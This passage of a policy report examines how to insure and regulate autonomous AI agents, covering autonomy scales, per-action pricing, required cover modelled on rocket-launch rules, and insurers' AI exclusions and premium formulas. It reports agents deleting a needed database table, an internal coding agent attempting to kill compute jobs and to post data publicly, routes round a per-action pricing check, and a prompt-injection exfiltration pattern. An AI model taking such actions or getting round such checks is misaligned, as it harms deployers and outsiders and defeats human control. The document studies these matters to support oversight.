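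Suppose the lender buys a better model that fails half as often, and trusts it enough to stop the reviews. The expected loss is now 0.015 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $637.50, nearly three times that of the old model with reviews. The failure rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for the expected loss without reviews to be no higher than before. A rule that reduced the required cover for more accurate models would reduce it here even though the expected loss had risen.

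All of these percentages are assumptions, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing to future work. They also assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. The rate could fall as automation increases, because a firm may test a system more thoroughly before leaving it unattended, or it could rise, because a system that handles more decisions will meet more unusual cases.

For a regulator, the most useful result is the proof that, if every failed output that gets carried out does harm, P(H | F, A) equals the chance that a failed output gets carried out. A tester can measure that chance by planting known errors and counting how many get carried out, without anyone first having to agree on the system's level of autonomy.

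Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

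If the lender's reviewers were no better than these testers, its expected loss with human review would be about $1,296 per application, slightly more than the $1,275 Srivastava and Sah assumed without review. Credit officers may well be more careful with their employer's money than the paid testers were with someone else's code. But lawmakers can't assume that a person who approves an action has checked it. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of these approval requests in ordinary use.

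The experiment is also a problem for any scale of autonomy levels. Replacing the human approver with the automatic check made the agent more autonomous but cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 86% to 11%. A rule that sets cover by level would therefore require more cover for the safer arrangement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, however. The automatic mode also lets agents run for longer and do more, and if that led them to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as with a human approver.

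Planting errors is a good way to expose a firm that adds a token approver, since the test shows how little the approver catches. But the firm could tell its staff when the auditor is coming. Even if the firm doesn't cheat, a short test could make its oversight look better than it is, given how quickly the testers' attention faded. An auditor would have to plant errors unannounced during long working days and repeat the test after every significant change.

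Srivastava and Sah also offer a score for A, from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three ratings: who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they detect a failure. Using the highest rating makes the score harder to game, because adding a human approver doesn't lower it if nobody would notice a failure for hours. But their examples don't follow this rule. They give the lender with human reviewers an A of 0.1, although human approval alone should put it at 0.5 or more. A legislature would do better to measure how many errors get through than to use the score.

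The formula also leads to a different answer from Interface's about who should insure. Srivastava and Sah suggest that the developer should answer mainly for P(F) and the deployer for P(H | F, A), because the deployer decides how much checking to do. Under Interface's levels, a deployer that removes its checks moves up the scale, which shifts liability towards the developer. Srivastava and Sah's division seems fairer when the deployer chose to remove the checks, but it works less well when the developer made that choice. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so many users' agents became more autonomous without a new model or any decision by those users.

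### Pricing each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing each action an agent attempts instead of grading systems. The agent has no passwords to the database or the payment system and can only send proposals to a separate program, which sorts them into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outsiders. Reading, adding data, and small payments go through without a charge.

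For every other action, the program uses a cautious estimate of how much more damage the action could do than a safe substitute. For deleting a table of data, the substitute is to log the proposal and delete nothing. If the estimate fits within what is left of a fixed reserve, the action goes ahead and the reserve shrinks by that amount, whether or not any harm follows. If it doesn't fit, the program carries out the substitute or passes the decision to a person. Chen uses the term *authority frontier* for the curve that shows how much of its authority the agent can use with each size of reserve.

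Suppose an agent takes 100 priced actions, and each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing more than its price. The reserve then guarantees that the chance of total losses ever exceeding the total charged is at most 1%. This guarantee fails if the estimates behind the prices are too optimistic.

Chen tried the method in four settings and compared the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority. It was 289 units for a simulated refund desk, 576 for recorded retail tasks, 1,014 for recorded airline tasks and 6,457 for a database, a 22-fold range. These are internal units, not insurance premiums. The order roughly follows how hard each setting's worst actions are to undo. In the database, a slightly larger reserve could sharply increase losses. With 6,250 units, no agent destroyed data, and the average loss was $227. With 6,500 units, the reserve was enough to allow deleting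 a table, agents did so in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947.

He also let three models work live on a database, with five runs for each task and setting. At a reserve of 500 units, the program prevented every loss, as expected, because the harmful actions cost far more than that. At 6,500 units, two OpenAI models deleted a table that looked unused but was needed, in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, with the same authority, deleted it in two. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that an insurer needs to know which model has the permissions.

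Legislators can learn most from Chen's attempts to cheat the system. The program assigned a $500 refund 675 units, more than the 500 available, and blocked it. Ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500 but used no units, because each counted as a small payment. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and assigning units to the total before any money goes out. In another test, an agent sent the command to delete a table through a general-purpose tool. The program assigned it 230 units instead of 1,000 and allowed it. Chen then changed the rules so that the program examines the command inside the tool call. He notes that the fixes cover only the cases he tested.

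Per-action pricing does well on verification, at least in principle. The program must always give the same answer for the same inputs, so an auditor could replay the records and check each decision, although Chen has yet to build the full test of this. Per-action pricing also copes with change better than an autonomy level does. An approval lapses if the contract or the relevant data changes before the agent acts, and the classes stay the same if the firm swaps the model. Token approval remains a problem. A large payment that doesn't fit the reserve can go to a person for signature, and preparing that draft costs nothing. If the person signs everything, the money goes out and the reserve is untouched. Charging for signed actions too, with a discount based on how many planted errors the signatory catches, would reduce the incentive to use a token approver.

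### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only on deployment may miss a capable model. If the law defines deployment as offering a system to customers, a developer can give its strongest model wide permissions on its own computers and owe no insurance. Internal use can also go wrong. Anthropic reports that an automatic check stopped two attempted actions by its coding agent inside the company. In one case, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of chips. In the other, it tried to post a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

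Liability insurance would not have paid for the lost training jobs, because the damage would have been Anthropic's own. It might have paid for the leak if the report had contained another company's secrets. An agent used inside a company can harm outsiders whenever it can reach the internet, so the duty to insure would have to depend on whether a system is used, rather than whether it is sold. A developer that runs its own model would then count as the model's deployer.

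Checking the stage would still be difficult, because an unreleased model has no customers who could report how it works, and the company that would pay the premium owns the records. Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could inspect the records and also plant errors of their own.

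## How much cover should each stage of autonomy require?

A regulator who knows what an agent may do, and how many of its errors people catch, must still decide how much cover to require. The simplest method is to set a fixed sum for each stage of autonomy, which anyone can look up without having to estimate anything. US aviation rules do something similar based on aircraft size. *14 C.F.R. Part 205—Aircraft Accident Liability Insurance* requires most airlines to carry at least $20 million of third-party cover per aircraft for each accident, with an exception for aircraft of 60 seats or fewer.

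The drawback of a fixed sum per stage is that deployments in the same stage can have very different amounts at stake. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) priced insurance for simulated customers, first by product alone and then by customer, task and the record of what the agent did. When priced by product alone, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial companies paid up to $55,000 too little. The dollar figures mean little, because the losses came from rules Xu and colleagues wrote, not from real claims. But a fixed sum per stage would likewise require too much cover from customers with little at stake and too little from those with a lot.

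A regulator could instead estimate each deployment's expected yearly loss and require, say, ten times that amount in cover. This would match cover to the deployment, but an expected loss doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 errors a year that cost $1,000 each, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an error that costs $1 billion. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, so both would need $10 million of cover. That is plenty for the first agent, but it would leave $990 million uninsured if the second made its $1 billion error.

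### How rocket licences do it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, bases the required cover on the *maximum probable loss*, the largest loss reasonably expected from a launch, including from rare disasters. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines a loss from harm to the public as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For losses involving government property and staff, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

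The FAA (2021) explained the calculation in a report to Congress. Its software simulates thousands of accidents, covering every moment the rocket could fail and every way it could behave afterwards. Each accident has a probability and a pattern of falling debris, which the software uses to count casualties (people killed or seriously injured). Adding up the probabilities gives the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The FAA finds the number of casualties that has a 1 in 10 million chance of being reached or exceeded, and values each casualty at $3 million. It estimates property damage from a similar probability curve.

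Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1 million chance of at least 10 casualties and a 1 in 10 million chance of at least 30. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, the maximum probable loss from casualties is 30 × $3 million, or $90 million. If the threshold were 1 in 1 million, it would be 10 × $3 million, or $30 million.

The threshold is partly a policy choice. *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an industry committee that the FAA convened, quotes the agency's original reasoning from 1996. The agency thought the chance of any casualty among the public was no more than about 1 in 1 million. If it had used that as the threshold, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and nobody would have had to insure. It didn't believe Congress wanted that, so it chose 1 in 10 million.

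The committee recommended moving to 1 in 1 million, which would save its members money. It pointed out that roughly 1,000 US launches since 1986 had injured no member of the public. That record is reassuring but inconclusive, because if each launch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, 1,000 launches would still pass without an injury more than a third of the time. The regulation still used 1 in 10 million in August 2026.

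The figure of $3 million per casualty is also debatable. It dates from the 1980s, when juries often awarded around $1 million for a death in a transport accident. Researchers hired by the FAA in 2015 suggested roughly doubling it, which would raise the $90 million in the example to about $180 million. The committee wanted to keep it at $3 million.

Rocket launches also show that setting cover as a multiple of expected loss can work badly. The committee reports a safety limit of 0.00003 casualties per launch on average. At $3 million per casualty, that is an expected loss of $90. Yet the committee says maximum probable losses are often around $100 million, so a regulator would have to multiply the expected loss by about a million to require that much cover.

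The required cover for harm to the public is capped at $500 million, or at the most that insurers worldwide will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less. Above the required amount, the government pays up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (about $3 billion by 2016). eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* makes this conditional on Congress providing the money and approving a compensation plan. The company bears any losses beyond that. Congress extended the arrangement through September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

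An AI regulator could copy several parts of this system, including the separate figure for each licence, the stated probability and the ceiling tied to what insurers will sell. The simulation is much harder to copy because the FAA's software relies on physics and on knowing where people live, and nobody can list all the ways an AI agent might fail, let alone give each a probability.

The threshold for an agent should also apply to a year of operation. A launch is a single event, but an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day takes 730,000 a year. If each action has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a given loss, the chance of that loss within a year is about 7%. This yearly threshold would probably have to be far less strict than 1 in 10 million, since no one could estimate such a small chance for an agent with any confidence.

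### A payment agent in five stages

The schedule below is an illustration, and neither a law nor a published proposal. In place of a simulation it uses a crude formula:

cover = largest loss per action × actions per day × days before anyone notices an error

Suppose a bookkeeping company pays bills from its clients' bank accounts. If its agent pays the wrong person, the company owes the client the money, so liability insurance applies.

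| Illustrative stage | What the payment agent does | Calculation | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice only | Lists the bills to pay, and a clerk pays them | The agent cannot move money | No figure from the formula |
| 2. Action after approval | Prepares payments of up to $5,000, and a clerk approves each one | $5,000 × 1 action | $5,000 |
| 3. Action within limits, reviewed later | Pays up to $5,000 at a time, and a clerk reviews the payments daily | $5,000 × 2,000 × 1 | $10 million |
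| 4. Unsupervised action in one domain | Pays up to $50,000 at a time, and errors surface after a week | $50,000 × 2,000 × 7 | $700 million |
| 5. Open-ended action across domains | Also opens accounts, borrows and signs contracts | No largest loss per action | No figure from the formula |

At stage 2 the formula counts a single action, assuming the clerk would stop an error before the next payment. At stage 1 the clerk could still act on bad advice, so a legislature might require a small fixed amount of cover or rely on the company's ordinary professional insurance.

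Stage 5 is a problem for insurers as well as for the formula. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can learn to price an agent only if the agent has a defined role, bounded permissions and records that the insurer can compare with others. They do not consider a general-purpose agent insurable by itself. A regulator could require the company to divide the agent's work into several roles, each with its own limits, and add up the cover for each. If the company can't do that, the regulator has no good basis for setting the amount of cover.

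The cover rises 70-fold from stage 3 to stage 4. The higher payment limit accounts for a factor of ten and the slower detection for a factor of seven, so the change of stage adds nothing by itself.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 4, $5,000 limit, errors surface within a day | $5,000 × 2,000 × 1 | $10 million |
| Stage 4, $500 limit, software finds errors within an hour | $500 × 2,000 × 1/24 | About $42,000 |
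| Stage 3, $50,000 limit, weekly review | $50,000 × 2,000 × 7 | $700 million |
| Stage 2, clerk approves everything, errors surface after 30 days | $5,000 × 2,000 × 30 | $300 million |

An unsupervised agent with small permissions and fast error detection needs less than 1% of the cover of the standard stage 3 agent. The $5,000 for stage 2 is right only if the clerk really checks. A regulator could use the planted-error tests from the previous section to decide whether to require $5,000 or something closer to $300 million.

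*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes each deployment by four separate properties: how much the system does by itself, where it may work, what it may do and what contains it. These seem a better basis for setting cover than a single stage number, because two agents at the same stage can differ in the other three properties, which determine how much they could lose.

The formula is deliberately pessimistic. The agent would lose $700 million only if it sent every payment for a week to the wrong place, each at the $50,000 limit, and recovered none of the money. That figure is closer to the maximum possible loss, which the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page distinguishes from the maximum probable loss.

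Suppose the stage 4 agent's payments average $2,000, and a faulty update has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of misdirecting all of them for a week. The loss would be $28 million. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, that loss counts as probable, so the required cover should be at least $28 million. But a thief who took over the agent would make every payment as large as the system allows. If the chance of that is similar, requiring $700 million of cover is no longer absurd.

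The direct loss is also limited to the money the agent can reach. If clients keep $60 million in the accounts and the agent can't borrow, it can misdirect about $60 million plus whatever clients deposit before someone notices. A regulator could require that much cover if it is less than the formula's result.

The formula can also set the required cover too low. If the agent fails to pay a client's $5,000 fire insurance premium and the client's warehouse then burns down, the client loses the value of the warehouse, not just $5,000. For jobs where a small action can do damage far greater than its price, the regulator would have to estimate the damage some other way.

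### What others have proposed

The published proposals closest to this schedule link insurance to autonomy but don't set an amount for each stage. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests measuring how much agency a system has and letting insurers base premiums on the result. High-agency systems in sensitive fields would cost more to insure unless they had safety mechanisms. Regulators could also require a minimum level of insurance, which the proposal leaves them to set. Zhu calls autonomy a "first-order rating variable" because it affects both how often claims arise and how large they are. He offers his five classes as a guide for insurers assessing a customer, not as a schedule of compulsory minimums.

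Some writers connect the question to legal status for AI systems. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, published in AI Frontiers, describes Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein as supporters of letting advanced AI systems own property and enter contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. In a passage Heller quotes, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott does not advocate legal personhood for AI, but accepts that a limited status might be justified if autonomous vehicles needed to hold their own insurance policies for injured pedestrians.

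*Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* discusses a sliding-scale version of legal personhood for AI systems. A court would test a system for qualities such as autonomy, intentionality and awareness. A system with enough of them would count as a legal person to a degree that could shield its developer from liability, somewhat as a company shields the people who run it.

Making an AI system liable in place of its developer would make insurance more important, because a system with no property cannot pay damages. If a payment agent became liable in this way, clients who lost $10 million could collect only from an insurance policy. The required cover would have to be in place before the developer was shielded from liability, and would have to match the whole possible loss, since no company would be liable for the rest. It is also unclear whose behavior the premium would change.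 A developer who paid it would have some reason to make the agent safer, but a law could achieve that more simply by leaving the developer liable.

### Who has to buy it

The obvious buyer of cover for the payment agent is its deployer, the bookkeeping company. The company sets the payment limit and decides how often a clerk reviews payments, so it can reduce its required cover by changing either one.

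Trout and colleagues think that companies deploying agents, the agents' developers and the providers of the underlying models all need insurance. But Trout, who works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, prefers a legal mandate on a few major developers, covering the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude, to a broad mandate with low limits and few restrictions.

These positions are compatible. A deployer's policy could follow the formula, since the deployer controls most of its inputs. A developer's policy could cover large losses from faults in the model, which no single customer's payment limit can contain. But without a rule about which policy pays first, a victim might wait years while the two insurers argued over whether the model or the missing review caused the loss.

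Rocket licences avoid that argument by requiring the launch company to buy insurance that also covers its customer, its contractors and subcontractors, and the government. Victims can then collect from a single policy. But the insurer must generally give up its right to recover money from any of the covered parties, so if a supplier's faulty valve destroys a house, the supplier doesn't have to repay the insurer.

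Copying the whole arrangement for AI would be a mistake. If the bookkeeping company's policy also protected the model's developer, and the insurer could not recover its payout from the developer, the developer would save nothing by fixing the model. A single policy that kept the insurer's right to recover, as British law on self-driving cars does, would suit AI better, provided the insurer could get the evidence it needed.

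Very small deployers, such as a plumber whose agent sends invoices, should not have to arrange a special policy. The company selling the agent could instead buy a group policy for all its customers and include the cost in the subscription. The policy would cover each customer only while they kept to the standard permissions.

### Moving between stages

A launch company must promptly report changes to the information it gave the FAA, and the agency can revise the required amount of insurance until the launch is over. An AI agent's permissions may change every week, so a similar rule for AI would have to work largely automatically. Required cover should rise as soon as a company raises an agent's payment limit, gives it another tool or checks it less often, even if the agent stays in the same stage.

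The number of actions used to set the required cover should be a limit enforced by software, because an agent that averages 2,000 payments a day could get stuck in a loop and make 50,000. The company could also reduce the required cover by lowering that limit.

The required cover should fall only when a company has evidence that its checks catch errors. Moving from weekly to daily checks would reduce the $700 million in the example to $100 million, so a company has a strong reason to report daily checks whether or not they catch anything. The regulator could grant the reduction only if the company's staff found planted errors within a day.

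Whether an action can be undone also matters. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a system at autonomy level 3 may carry out acts of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision, but must refer anything outside its domain to a person. A level 4 system may also carry out highly important acts, but only within a bounded domain and subject to a condition about reversibility. Xu and colleagues found that irreversibility was the most important component of their risk score. A bank that held each of the payment agent's payments for 24 hours might reduce the possible loss more than an inattentive clerk who approved each one.

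Stages with fixed sums also make the cost of cover jump at each threshold. Suppose the law required $10 million of cover for agents that could cause losses of up to $10 million, and $100 million for agents that could cause slightly more. If cover cost 1% of the limit each year, moving to the higher stage would cost a company an extra $900,000 a year. The company could avoid this by keeping a clerk who approved everything the agent proposed, or by splitting one agent into two. A formula that raises the required cover continuously with the potential loss removes the jump, and applying it to the combined potential losses of all a company's agents removes the incentive to split them.

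### Companies that cannot get cover

The launch rule accepts other proof that a company can pay, such as money in escrow, which a third party holds until someone has a valid claim on it. The industry committee asked the FAA to make clear that companies could also use surety bonds, guarantees from a parent company, or letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay.

Such substitutes don't necessarily weaken the incentive to be careful. A company that puts $10 million of its own money in escrow could lose all of it, so it has a reason to avoid errors even without an insurer. The issuer of a surety bond normally tries to recover any payout from the company. A parent's guarantee is less reliable, because the disaster that ruins a subsidiary may ruin its parent too. Trout would also bar developers from meeting a mandate through a *pure captive*, an insurer that belongs to the company it covers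 and insures nobody else, because it would add little outside scrutiny and perhaps little outside money.

The launch rule's condition on deductibles is worth copying. A launch company may have a deductible only if it keeps that money available for claims. Otherwise, if the company went bankrupt, victims would have to bear the deductible themselves.

Escrow is not much use to a company without $10 million to spare. A three-person bookkeeping firm with revenue of $400,000 would have to spend a quarter of it on $10 million of cover, again at 1% a year. A fixed sum for every stage 3 agent would exclude such a firm, but the formula lets it reduce the cover it needs by restricting the agent. If it limits the agent to 200 payments a day of at most $500 each, and finds errors within a day, it needs only $100,000 of cover, which would cost about $1,000 a year at the same rate.

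A firm whose work requires large payments has fewer options. The launch committee thought $300 million to $400 million of cover was "most likely unachievable" across the commercial space industry, which has had decades to build a relationship with insurers. Trout and colleagues believe companies could have billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers work together to make the agents easier to insure. Until then, a $700 million requirement would stop many companies from running the stage 4 agent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited".

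The launch rule deals with this by never requiring more cover than insurers will sell at a reasonable cost. But rocket companies also have a government promise to cover claims above that amount, which AI companies lack. If an AI law copied only the ceiling, and a bookkeeping company could buy at most $100 million of cover, a $700 million loss would leave its clients to recover the other $600 million from a company that almost certainly didn't have it. For this agent, it would be better to lower the payment limit to $5,000 and find errors within a day, which brings the requirement back to $10 million.

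## What do insurers cover today, and how do they set the price?

A company that runs an AI agent may already have some insurance for harm the agent causes, because many business policies predate these systems and don't mention them. Insurers call this *silent coverage*. For example, the law firm Fenwick says a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) policy could pay when software fails. E&O insurance covers clients' losses from faulty services, so the bookkeeping company in the previous section would probably claim on such a policy if its agent paid the wrong supplier.

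The insurer probably never charged for that risk. If the company replaces three clerks with an AI agent, its premium may stay the same, and neither side will know whether the policy covers the agent's mistakes until they dispute a claim. Trout and colleagues add that insurers learn little from silent coverage, because they can't see which claims involve AI. They cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

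Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that after the NotPetya attack of 2017, Lloyd's told insurers in part of the property market to state by 2020 whether their policies covered cyber losses.

### The exclusions of January 2026

Most new policy wording on AI excludes cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This is the basic cover a business buys against injuring people, damaging property, or causing harms such as libel. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives ISO's descriptions of the exclusions. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes all of this cover where the harm arises out of generative AI.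 CG 40 48 removes only cover for "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes libel. CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from the separate cover for a company's products and finished work.

ISO's definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Trout and colleagues object that this groups chatbots with agents that act. The wording could also lead to disputes about causes. Suppose the restaurant robot from the first section uses a language model to understand orders, and burns a guest because a wheel comes off. The owner would blame the wheel, but the insurer might argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

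These forms matter less to the bookkeeping company because general liability insurance rarely covers a client's purely financial loss anyway. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more because it extends to E&O policies and, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer might be able to refuse a claim just because the client alleges that an AI agent sent the payment.

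*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. It also cites a count of 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Those are regulatory filings, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. CSIS reports, for example, that AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that nobody will know how widely insurers use the forms until policies come up for renewal.

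Regulators rarely reject these filings, but sources differ on how often they approve them. CSIS cites a report that regulators approved more than 80% of requests. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts approvals at just over 41% and rejections at less than 1%. The lower approval rate may include filings still awaiting a decision.

According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting additional exclusions for agentic AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

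### Policies written for AI

A small market now sells cover that names AI expressly. The table draws on Leung and colleagues and on CSIS.

| Seller | Cover | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL | Addition to a cyber policy, for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models | October 2024 |
| Armilla, backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital | AI liability, up to $25 million | April 2025, with the limit raised in January 2026 |
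| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Liability for AI agents, up to $50 million, tied to an audit | July 2025 |
| Coalition | Addition that pays for responding to deepfakes | December 2025 |
| Testudo | Liability for businesses that use generative AI | January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover in seven kinds of policy | June 2026 |

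Munich Re has also sold a performance guarantee for AI models since 2018. In September 2026, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following the insurer Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

Some of these products leave out the customers who most need them. CSIS notes that AXA XL's addition does not cover companies that use somebody else's model, such as ChatGPT. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced the cover that contractors were losing. The state licenses the insurers that sell admitted products and oversees their policy forms.

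The limits would be enough for a modest mandate. The stage 3 payment agent in the previous section needed $10 million of cover, which either Armilla or AIUC could in principle provide. The stage 4 agent needed $700 million, or fourteen policies of AIUC's maximum size. Large companies combine policies from many insurers, but few insurers sell this kind of cover. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 news report that CSIS cites.

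Deployers also can't count on recovering much from the company that made the model. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, although AI companies make an exception for some intellectual property claims. If the bookkeeping company pays $60,000 a year for a model and a fault in the model misdirects $10 million, the company could recover at most $60,000 under such a contract.

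### How much of the risk do insurers cover?

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market in a paper first released in May 2026. They listed 55 threats, from false outputs to deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and insurance item using public material, with language models helping to find sources. They discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious label where they still couldn't agree.

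| Position on the threat | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | |

Leung and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because the coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might be narrower. They also counted ISO's exclusions against only three threats, while warning that the wording could apply to many more. The share also depends on which products they listed, and more than half were listed because they cover AI. For these reasons, the figure does not show that insurers cover half of AI risk.

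In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, published a table, reproduced by CSIS, that shows much less cover than Leung and colleagues found. It compares 14 AI risks with eight standard kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marks 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. The difference is largely because the table leaves out specialist products. It also has no category for policies that don't mention AI, so an older policy might pay for some of the losses it marks as excluded. The cover of a company that has bought no new insurance is probably closer to this table than to Leung and colleagues' 52.7%.

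Cover also varies widely by threat. Leung and colleagues found eight products that expressly cover false outputs, but none that covers employees using AI tools without permission. No product expressly covers or excludes the "lethal trifecta", an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make such an agent send out the private data. Leung and colleagues think a company should remove one of those three abilities before seeking insurance.

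CSIS describes insurers' response to AI as regulation by withdrawal. In earlier cases such as fire, insurers set conditions for cover, and those conditions became safety standards. With AI, more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, while only a few specialists offered conditional cover. CSIS thinks the main obstacle is a lack of information, because an insurer can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market, the organisers said most answers rested on opinion, not data.

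CSIS also cites the Geneva Association's finding that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. It fails on the largest possible loss and the information gap, but CSIS gives the third test as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison overstates how hard AI is to insure, since an insurer would price bad customer service and copyright infringement separately.

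There is stronger evidence that insurers have permission to exclude AI risks than that they have actually excluded them. CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but this is also untested. Business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, but that was before ISO's exclusions took effect. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to check companies' safeguards, which would both help insurers set prices.

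### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Several of them work for firms that would gain from a larger market. Three, including Trout, work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains a safety standard that the report compares with its rivals. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. The report discloses this conflict and adds that not every author endorses every claim. The conflict is more reason to doubt the report's optimistic claims about how fast the market can grow than to doubt its formula, which is mostly ordinary insurance arithmetic.

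The first three terms give the expected loss. *Severity* is the cost of an incident. Records of AI claims are scarce, but an insurer can often use figures from similar human mistakes. For example, a defamatory statement costs about the same whoever wrote it. *Red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, helps show how bad the worst incidents could be.

*Probability* is harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations, which run the customer's own system on realistic tasks and count the failures. General benchmarks are not specific enough, because two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates. Evaluations also measure the current version of a system, whereas claims records come from systems that may no longer exist.

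*Exposure* is how much the customer uses the system. Insurers usually estimate it from revenue, but the model's supplier could report actual usage, much as a device in a car reports mileage.

The *system specification* adjusts the price for features such as safeguards, human oversight and what the agent is allowed to do. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. If evaluators tested the agent with its safeguards switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects them, and adjusting the price for them again would count them twice.

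*Sector* accounts for the same mistake costing more in finance than in stock control. The *accumulation loading* is an extra charge for the chance that many customers claim at once, and Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain term. The *profit margin* is a share of the premium, so it appears as a divisor. No other term covers the insurer's running costs, so the margin would have to pay for those too.

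### One premium, worked through

The stage 3 payment agent, for example, makes 2,000 payments a day of up to $5,000 each. The figures below are invented. An evaluator gives the agent 20,000 test invoices and it pays four of them wrongly, or one in 5,000. The company recovers the money nine times out of ten, so one payment in 50,000 leads to a claim.

| Input | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
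| Severity | $2,000 per claim | |
| Probability | 1 claim in 50,000 payments | |
| Exposure | 500,000 payments a year | $20,000 |
| System specification | × 0.9 for good logs and a daily review | $18,000 |
| Sector | × 1.5 for handling clients' money | $27,000 |
| Accumulation loading | × 1.2 | $32,400 |
| Profit margin | 20%, so ÷ 0.8 | $40,500 |

The $40,500 premium is a rough estimate. A system that makes four errors in 20,000 tests could easily have a true error rate from about a quarter to two and a half times the observed rate, which puts the premium anywhere from about $11,000 to $104,000. With 40 errors in 200,000 tests, the range would shrink to between $29,000 and $55,000, so more testing is worth paying for.

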